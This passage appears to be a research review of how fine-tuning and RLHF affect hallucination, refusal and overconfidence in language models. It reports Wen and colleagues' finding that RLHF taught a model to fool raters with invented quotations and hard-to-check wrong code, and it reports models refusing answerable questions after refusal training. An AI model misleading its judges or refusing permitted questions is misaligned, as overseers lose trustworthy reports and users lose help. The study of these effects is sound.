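In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions, chosen so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On familiar test questions, the model tended to choose the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its answers approached an even split between B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

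They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was given the true answer to every question, and it gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was given "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly declined to answer such questions. The third was given just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at much the same rate. So admissions of ignorance in the training data have to be attached to questions that the model being trained cannot answer.

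The pattern also held for Mistral 7B and for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess on a four-option question earns −1.75 on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, but declined when it scored 0. All of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so they do not show how the same data would affect a model whose weights are all being trained.

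### Training on refusals

Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already proposed fine-tuning a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge. They found that the tendency to refuse such questions carried over to other tasks. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer first finds the questions that the model gets wrong and then fine-tunes it to answer them with a refusal such as "I don't know".

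Meta used a more automated version for Llama 3, in which no human has to guess what the model knows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adopts the principle that this stage of training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took a passage from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They had the model answer the question several times, then prompted it to compare those answers with the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training answer.

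The model may also refuse questions it could have answered, a worry Goldberg raised in his essay. One cause is that knowledge is a matter of degree. In the PaLM experiment, 40% of the facts were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown, meaning the model got them right on some attempts and wrong on others. A developer who tests each question only once will label many of these as unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues measured the cost when they replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The published accuracy and response rates give these shares of all test questions:

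| Training answer for Unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels removed about 60% of the wrong answers and about one in six of the right ones. That is a good trade in many settings, but the paper's headline figure, a rise in accuracy on attempted questions from 43.0% to 61.8%, does not show the loss of right answers. The labels also made long training much less harmful.

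### Long answers

If a model knows half the facts for a biography, "I don't know" is a poor training label. The ideal training answer would include only those facts, but writing such answers by hand takes a lot of work. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that gives an answer 2 points for each true fact and deducts 3 for each false one.

But a reward model has gaps in its knowledge too. If its unfamiliar training examples mostly had high scores, it will tend to give unfamiliar claims high scores, and the policy will learn to make more of them. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a conservative reward model on answers generated by the same pretrained model it was built from. That model's answers are mostly false where it lacks knowledge, so the reward model learns to associate unfamiliar material with low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard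 reward model on answers from GPT-3.5.

In the 2024 preprint by Kang and colleagues, the average share of true facts in biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model, and 64% with the conservative one. For plots of books and films, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the conservative reward stated at least as many true facts as the fine-tuned one, so its higher share did not come only from saying less. However, FActScore, the automatic fact-checker, supplied both the training labels and the test results, so part of the gain may be specific to that checker.

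### Rewriting answers to fit the model

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) addressed long answers by changing the fine-tuning data. They call an example knowledge-aligned if the base model (the pretrained model before fine-tuning) knows every claim in the answer that the prompt does not supply. They compared four ways to produce such examples from the same 3,468 English prompts and crowd-written answers in the Open Assistant dataset.

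Two of the methods already existed. FLAME replaces the human answer with one written by the base model, on the theory that a model mostly writes what it knows. UNIT_cut breaks the human answer into claims and deletes those that the base model considers improbable. Both methods only approximate what the model knows, because a base model can write falsehoods and the probability of a claim depends partly on its wording.

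Evidence Rewrite, the first of the new methods, adds a fact-check to the idea behind FLAME:

1. A classifier picks out the prompts that call for factual knowledge. The others keep their human answers.
2. The base model writes an answer, then a longer and more detailed version.
3. GPT-4o mini splits this into claims and checks each one against passages from Wikipedia.
4. GPT-4o mini writes a new answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too little is left.

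Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall what it contains:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice, without seeing the claim.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each reply implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
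5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions drew a reply that implies it, and no more than two drew one that contradicts it.
6. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims from the answer, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, this removed 21% of the claims that needed knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Some of the removed claims were true. One human answer correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe, but Qwen gave 27% in all ten replies, so the figure was removed. Another identified a lyric from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but Qwen attributed it to U2 every time, so the answer was replaced with a refusal.

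The tests are imperfect. Qwen gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in nine of ten replies, but the claim was removed because the questions also asked for the city and three replies named the wrong one. About 5% of the removed claims were supported by at least six of ten replies.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on each version of the data. They had the models describe 500 varied entities (WildHalu) and write biographies of 500 people. They then checked the claims automatically. Claim precision excludes refusals and claims that the evidence neither supported nor refuted.

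| Training data | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: claim precision | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT_cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
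| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite had the highest precision but reduced coverage. Judging from the figures for biographies, it cut false claims by about 78% and supported claims by 49%. UNIT_cut removed about a third of the false claims and almost no supported ones, while FLAME did not help. UNIT_cut may therefore be a better choice than Recall Rewrite for a developer who wants informative answers.

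In the paper's most striking result, its version of FActScore on biographies rises from 34.1 to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. However, this metric counts each refusal as a perfect answer, so the 252 refusals contribute about 50 of the 76 points. Most of the refusals are appropriate, since nearly all are about people or things that the ordinary fine-tuned model hallucinated about, but the Recall Rewrite model also refused to describe some well-known entities.

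The number of refusals in the training data strongly affects the results. In a separate test with 100 refusal examples instead of 302, Recall Rewrite's precision on biographies was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT_cut's, and it produced far fewer supported claims. On WildHalu, its precision was still 82.8%.

A controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues gives the clearest support for Schulman's argument in realistic data. They made three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of other answers, varying only which of the claims requiring knowledge they kept. When the base model knew all of these claims, the fine-tuned model refused 214 of the 500 biographies and had a claim precision of 51.8%. With half of them unknown, it refused 13 and precision fell to 39.5%. With all of them unknown, it refused 4 and precision was 39.1%. Despite training on the same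 refusals, the model rarely refused if its other training answers went beyond its knowledge. The answers in the two sets with unknown claims were somewhat shorter, which the experiment did not control for. Half unknown was also about as bad as all unknown, whereas for PaLM the harm had been proportional to the share of unknown claims.

On UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones about false premises or invented things, Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more of both:

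| Question set | Unanswerable questions refused: original answers | Unanswerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: original answers | Answerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC (invented concepts) | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ (invented nouns) | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall. On RefuNQ, the model refused almost half of the questions it should have tried to answer. The share of questions it correctly chose to answer or refuse rose by only 2.6 points on RefuNQ and 3.8 on NEC, and fell by 1.8 on FalseQA. The model mostly became more willing to refuse, and improved modestly at distinguishing questions it should answer from those it should refuse.

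General ability fell only slightly, from an average of 69.8 to 68.9 across tests of coding, school mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions. The drop in instruction following came entirely from 30 refusals among 541 prompts. Most of the refused prompts were requests for creative writing, which Goldberg's argument does not cover.

The results were similar but smaller for OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from each stage of training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand answers rewritten with Recall Rewrite raised its precision from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies, where refusals rose from 3 to 120. The official OLMo model, which had gone through preference training and reinforcement learning on far more data, scored lower on WildHalu (78.5%) but higher on biographies (51.8%). Becker and colleagues did not combine the two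 approaches, so it is unknown whether the gains would add up.

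## InstructGPT and GPT-4: human raters mark invented content

Schulman and Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to discourage invented answers. OpenAI had by then trained InstructGPT (announced in January 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) on human rankings. Both models are obsolete, but InstructGPT's results became critics' main evidence against Goldberg's essay, and GPT-4 was an early case of a developer collecting reward-model data specifically to reduce hallucination.

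### What the raters were told

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the example answers for SFT, ranked model outputs for the reward model and later rated the finished models. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions in OpenAI's web interface.

In the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published, a good answer is helpful, truthful and harmless. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. A summary should use only what is in the input. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than reply "It's not totally clear". The instructions covered both faithfulness to a source and factuality.

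When contractors ranked outputs for training, they put helpfulness above truthfulness. In the final evaluations, however, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. Even then, a much more helpful answer could rank above a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was something like medicine or law.

For each answer, a contractor gave a quality score from 1 to 7 and ticked yes or no on a list of faults, including hallucination. The contractor then ranked all the answers to that prompt. The reward model was trained only on the rankings, so an invented detail was penalised only if it made the contractor rank the answer lower. Suppose a summary is clear except for an invented date, and the contractor ranks it second of four. It ranks higher in two of its three pairwise comparisons, and both train the reward model to score it higher.

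The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in their training data. Reward models with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all the policies, which had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Hallucination with a supplied text

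The contractors' yes/no flags supplied the hallucination results. These cover closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain nothing that is absent from the input. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced InstructGPT, gives these rates:

| Model | Closed-domain answers with hallucination |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (pretrained only) | 41.4% |
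| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT (RLHF) | 17.2% |

Ouyang and colleagues report 21% for InstructGPT, and it isn't clear why the two figures differ. By either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3 and more than twice as often as the SFT model.

The table does not show whether reinforcement learning undid some of the gains from SFT, because the SFT model in it is not the one from which the RLHF models started. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the table for 16 passes through the example answers. They started RLHF from a different version, which had made two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and they did not report how often that version hallucinated. Reinforcement learning reduced hallucination a lot if that version's rate was 30%, but doubled it if the rate was 8%.

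The gap may have other causes. Contractors ranked answers for helpfulness first, which may have favoured those that added something extra. The length of the example answers may also matter. They averaged only 38 tokens for prompts that contractors wrote and 88 for customers' prompts, so a model that imitates them has fewer chances to add an unsupported detail, and the flag recorded only whether an answer contained one. Closed-domain prompts also made up a larger share of the SFT data (27%) than of the reward model's data (19%). Ouyang and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

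### Answers from memory

On TruthfulQA, where the questions come without a source text, the SFT and RLHF models swapped places. The paper reports how many answers were true and how many were both true and informative, according to classifiers trained for the purpose. For the 175-billion-parameter models, with a plain question-and-answer prompt, those figures divide the answers as follows:

| Model | Not true | True but uninformative | True and informative |
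|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| RLHF | 24.5% | 0.3% | 75.2% |
| RLHF with pretraining mixed in (the main InstructGPT) | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |

SFT removed about a third of the untrue answers, but nearly all of their replacements were uninformative. RLHF removed about two thirds, and most of the replacements were informative.

The improvement was smaller in other tests. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gains in their human evaluation as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. OpenAI's post gives TruthfulQA scores of 22.4% for GPT-3, 20.6% for SFT and 41.3% for InstructGPT. According to the caption in the AI Incident Database's copy of the post, OpenAI combined its results across model sizes.

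Results also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the SFT model's share of true answers rose from 51.5% to 85.2%, although only 20.6% of its answers were then both true and informative. The main InstructGPT model's share of true answers fell from 71.2% to 61.0%, which is odd for a model trained to follow instructions. These results suggest that a single TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of a model's honesty.

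Two of the paper's examples show faults that the raters' instructions did not prevent, or may even have caused. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT cited "some experts" who believe that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Raters following the instructions for the final evaluations would have marked this down, but few training prompts contained false premises, which the researchers think is why the model accepted this one. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging even when the answer was obvious.

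### The dispute over imitation and RLHF

Commenting on Goldberg's essay in April 2023, eminorhan raised the InstructGPT paper's closed-domain results. Figure 4 of the paper shows the SFT model hallucinating less than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models. The commenter argued that if imitation teaches a model to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects this, the SFT model should hallucinate more than the others.

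Another commenter, tomatopuree, replied that the chart was misleading because it pools the three model sizes. As tomatopuree read the appendix, the SFT model hallucinated less only at 175 billion parameters, and only slightly.

The chart does pool the model sizes because, according to its caption, there was too little data to separate them. Only 11.8% of the test prompts were closed-domain. But the rest of the reply is hard to reconcile with the published rates. The pooled gap between SFT and InstructGPT is 9.4 percentage points. If each size supplied a third of the ratings, and SFT had no advantage at the two smaller sizes, the gap at 175 billion parameters would have to be at least 28 points. The largest InstructGPT would then have hallucinated far more than the smaller ones.

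The pooled rates could still mislead if the mix of model sizes differed between the two methods. For example, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model was the baseline for other comparisons, so it may have received more ratings than its smaller versions. This is difficult to settle because the appendix charts the hallucination ratings by size but doesn't list the underlying numbers. A gap confined to the largest model would still weaken the case for RLHF, since that model was the most capable of the three.

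The commenter also pointed out that InstructGPT was better at following instructions and explicit constraints, and counted failures to do so as kinds of hallucination. Under the usual definitions these failures are a different fault, because a summary that runs to three paragraphs when the user asked for two may contain nothing invented.

A better defence of Goldberg is that the contractors rated hallucination on tasks with a supplied text, whereas his argument is about answers from memory. His essay describes supervised training as very effective for tasks with a supplied text, so he would have predicted the SFT model's low hallucination rate, which also fits the FaithDial results.

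This defence works, but only for a narrower claim about RLHF. The InstructGPT results don't support the idea that RLHF reduces every kind of hallucination, because on closed-domain tasks the model that hallucinated least had been trained only to imitate people.

The TruthfulQA results are closer to Goldberg's subject, and they support half of his case. RLHF made the model much more truthful than imitation did. But imitation did not make it less truthful than GPT-3, at least by the classifiers' count, as untrue answers fell from 71.6% to 48.5%. TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of the argument because its questions are about popular misconceptions, and a model may well have seen both the myth and the correction in pretraining. Schulman and Goldberg were worried about facts the model had never learned, and the experiments by Gekhman, Kang and their colleagues are much better evidence on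 those.

### GPT-4: pairs made to target hallucination

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and its accompanying system card describe the same three stages of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. OpenAI added two sets of comparisons aimed at reducing hallucination.

To reduce false statements about the world, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual. It added further labelled comparisons and trained its reward models on them. The flagged answers have the advantage of coming from real conversations, but users can flag only the errors they notice, so a convincing fabrication about an obscure subject is likely to go unflagged.

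For answers that should stick to a supplied text, GPT-4 generated the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. It receives the prompt and the answer, with an instruction to list all hallucinations.
3. If it lists any, it rewrites the answer without them.
4. It checks the new answer in the same way.
5. If it finds no more hallucinations, the original and the rewritten answer become a pair, with the rewritten one preferred. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

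If GPT-4's summary of the passage that wrongly dates the first ascent of Everest to 1952 added that the climbers reached the top on 29 May, the check should list the day and the rewrite should remove it. The wrong year would stay, because the passage supports it. Training on these pairs makes the model more faithful to the source but not more factual.

Such pairs should teach the reward model more about hallucination than an ordinary ranking does, because the two answers should differ mainly in the invented content.

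The weakness is that GPT-4 writes, checks and edits the answers. If it overlooks an invented claim, that claim stays in the preferred answer. If it wrongly lists a supported claim as invented, the reward model learns to prefer an answer with that claim removed. The rewrites may also tend to be shorter than the originals, in which case the reward model could learn to favour brevity as well as faithfulness. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4's lists were correct.

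### What GPT-4 gained

OpenAI reports that in internal tests GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding content absent from a supplied text. To test for false statements, OpenAI reviewed real answers that had been flagged as not factual and established the correct facts where it could. To test for content absent from the text, it used human evaluators and GPT-4 itself as an automatic judge. A model may miss the same unsupported claims when judging as when writing, so the human ratings matter, but the published figure does not separate them from GPT-4's.

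The 29-point gain is also hard to interpret without a starting level. A rise from 50% to 79% would remove 58% of the failures, while a rise from 70% to 99% would remove nearly all of them. The whole gain cannot be attributed to the new comparisons, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are different pretrained models. GPT-4 started with more knowledge, as its much higher exam scores show.

TruthfulQA allows a fairer comparison because OpenAI also tested GPT-4 before RLHF. The pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. OpenAI says its work on hallucination raised accuracy from 30% in an earlier version to around 60%. RLHF did not make GPT-4 better informed in general, since the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 learned to prefer the correct answer over the popular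 one.

Even so, this result is weaker than it looks. The test had GPT-4 choose among given answers, which is easier than writing one. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had ended up in its RLHF data. RLHF also changed the model in many other ways, such as worsening its calibration, so the before-and-after comparison does not isolate the effect of the hallucination pairs.

OpenAI withheld details that would help to resolve this. Citing competition and safety, it disclosed nothing further about GPT-4's size, computing power, dataset construction or training method. It did not say how many flagged answers or rewritten pairs it used, or what share of the reward model's data they accounted for. It also published no comparison with a GPT-4 trained without them, which would show whether they worked.

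## RLHF when raters cannot check the answer

Human raters may not have time to check an answer against a long source or to check a complicated program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what RLHF does under those conditions and concluded that it makes wrong answers more convincing. Another group later tried to repeat part of the work and found serious faults in the training setup, which leave some of the results in doubt.

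### Approval without accuracy

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on example arguments, then trained it by reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on human judgements of whether an answer and its argument were correct, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

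The second task was programming. Each problem had an average of 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare the output with the correct one. A program counted as correct if it passed them all, but the training reward required it to pass only the two easiest. The reward was meant to imitate human raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated with human judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as human judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

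Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading-comprehension answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs. The readers had the passage but only three minutes, although reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes about fifteen minutes. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

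| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance.

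The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but raters found the evidence it invented after RLHF more convincing. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model backed a wrong answer with long made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's incorrect programs also became harder to read after RLHF, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and some passed every test the rater wrote. One of them passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

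Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. The problem therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model. At first they got a similar result, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

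The cause was in the code, which cut every story to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it couldn't recognise the right answer and had little to reward except persuasiveness.

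Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't mention any of this. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the table was abbreviated.

They then gave both models the full story. This required a model that could handle longer inputs, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

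A further run kept the new model and prompts but again left out part of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story mattered. However, Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking here as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and accuracy did not fall in this run. The original model or prompts must therefore have contributed to the original reward hacking, although their summary blames it entirely on the missing text. If reward hacking were defined more broadly, as raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure, it would also include a rising reward with flat accuracy.

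The replication leaves a good deal untested. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure whether raters would approve more wrong answers from the corrected model. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which lacked the story in the same way. For programming, they only inspected the setup, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Those limits might have encouraged dense code. But the programming reward was computed by running the program, so it provided some information about correctness, and the programming result is less damaged than the reading ones.

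Wen and colleagues replied that the limit on the reward model's information was deliberate. They argued that real raters cannot read a long source every time they judge an answer, and that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. The first point is a fair defence of a weak judge, but it doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the text, since a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a story would normally give it the story. Wen and colleagues took the idea of a judge without the source from an earlier study, which also gave its judges help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

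### What a judge can penalise

Neither side disputes that optimising for human approval can reward misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF. Both positions rest on the premise that a reward can penalise only the hallucinations its judge can detect.

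A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that admitting ignorance scores 0, an invented answer gains g if the judge believes it, and it loses λ if the judge catches it. If the judge catches a share d of inventions, then

expected reward for inventing = (1 − d) g − d λ

The expected reward for an invented answer is positive whenever d is below g/(g + λ). If g and λ are both 1, the judge has to catch at least half of all invented answers to keep their expected reward from being positive. In the reading task with the general reward model, raters rejected 53% of wrong answers before RLHF and 30% afterwards. If their judgments had set this reward, the expected reward for a wrong answer would have risen from −0.07 to +0.40.

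Raising λ to 3 would lower the required detection rate to 25%. But d can fall during training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge misses. A heavier penalty also does more harm when the judge mistakes a true claim for an invented one. A judge with no source may be unable to tell a real quotation from a fake one, in which case no value of λ helps. Developers can instead give the judge better evidence, for example by ranking answers with an automatic fact-check.

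### Raters and assured wording

When raters cannot easily check an answer, they rely on how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then had crowd workers mark the errors. The researchers also annotated a sample themselves for comparison. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

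Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though better answers may simply sound more assertive. In a separate experiment by the same group, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors. The refusals included replies such as "I can't help you with that", so the experiment didn't directly test "I don't know". Still, a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to score a wrong answer higher than no answer.

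Raters may penalise doubt more than they reward certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted hedges and expressions of certainty in human preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, but expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. In pairwise comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Reinforcement learning can amplify even small preferences like these if they are consistent. The study also found that RLHF models used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while pretrained and instruction-tuned versions did the opposite.

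Reward models have a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on the same response with either a high or a low confidence score attached. Every model tested preferred the high score, though to varying degrees. This is consistent with a bias against expressing doubt, since a low score is a kind of hedge.

The bias would do less harm if models sounded sure only when they had good reason to. But *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between the measured assertiveness of models' explanations and their internal certainty, so rewarding assured wording does little to reward knowledge. The bias is also not inevitable, because OpenAI told its raters to reward humility, and this seems to have given InstructGPT the opposite fault of hedging on questions with obvious answers.

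### Confident errors at each stage of training

A model's confidence shows in the probability it assigns to its answer, as well as in its wording. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns 80%. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes the pretrained model as well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, and much less so after RLHF. The report compares the model only before and after the later training, so it does not show which part of that training made calibration worse.

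Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed open models through each stage. They asked 22,267 short factual questions and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer:

confidence = exp[ (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. A two-token name with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92 has a confidence of about 0.954. Huang and colleagues call an error confident if the wrong answer's confidence is at least 0.95. In five pairs of models, the chat version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as its pretrained base.

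Their most useful results come from Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) followed SFT. It trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. The final column below is calculated from the published shares.

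| Stage | Confident and right, share of all questions | Confident and wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose from 63 to 852, but confident right answers nearly quadrupled over the same stages. Much of the increase in errors therefore comes from the model assigning high probabilities to answers of all kinds. The final column is a better guide to reliability, and its figure still got about three times worse. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on no more than 5% of these answers, and only the pretrained model met that standard.

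Raters' preference for confident wording can't fully explain the increase in confident errors, because these errors increased during both SFT, which uses no rankings, and the final stage, where a program computed the reward. The stages also used different data and amounts of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of each method.

Huang and colleagues put much of the blame on the form of the DPO loss:

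DPO loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ is how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training keeps increasing Δ even when the model lacks the knowledge to tell the two answers apart. The proposed remedy caps βΔ, with a lower cap for prompts where the original model was less certain. After eight passes through the data, Mistral 7B made 35% fewer confident errors with the cap than with standard DPO. After one pass the reduction was only 2.4%, so the cap mainly helps when training is unusually long.

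The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. For Qwen3 8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table, a factor of 35, but from 92 to 924 in another, a factor of 10. The chat models are less accurate than their pretrained versions in the main results but more accurate in an appendix. The direction of the effect is the same throughout, but its size is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights, not to the chat format of the prompts. But when they removed the chat format, most of the additional errors disappeared for two of the three models tested. For Llama 3 8B, the count fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the pretrained model.

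The errors do seem to be real. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 98.6% were false. The errors are also stable, since 68% of Mistral's recurred when the researchers sampled the answer again with some randomness. By the standard Yona and colleagues propose, many of these would be honest mistakes.

The main test asked models only for a name, without telling them they could decline. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues told models to reply "I do not know" if they were unsure. Qwen3 8B then avoided 75% of its confident errors but lost 35% of its confident right answers. Llama 3.1 8B avoided only 5% of its confident errors and lost about 1% of its right answers.

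## FactTune and FLAME: ranking answers by an automatic fact-check

A program that looks up each claim in Wikipedia can catch made-up claims that a hurried human rater would miss, and it costs much less than a careful rater. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have one short biography checked by hand. At that price, checking the 2,880 biographies in FactTune's training set would have cost about $11,500.

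FactTune (2023) and FLAME (2024) therefore replaced the rater with an automatic check. Both worked with Llama models that are now obsolete, but much of the later work on factuality training started from them. They share a basic procedure:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
3. A checker scores every claim, and the average becomes the answer's score.
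4. Two answers to the same prompt form a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred.
5. The model trains on the pairs.

Suppose a model writes two biographies of the same person. The long one makes 24 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 18 (75%). The short one makes 10, of which Wikipedia supports 9 (90%). The short one ranks higher because a larger share of its claims is supported, although it contains half as many supported claims.

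### Direct preference optimisation

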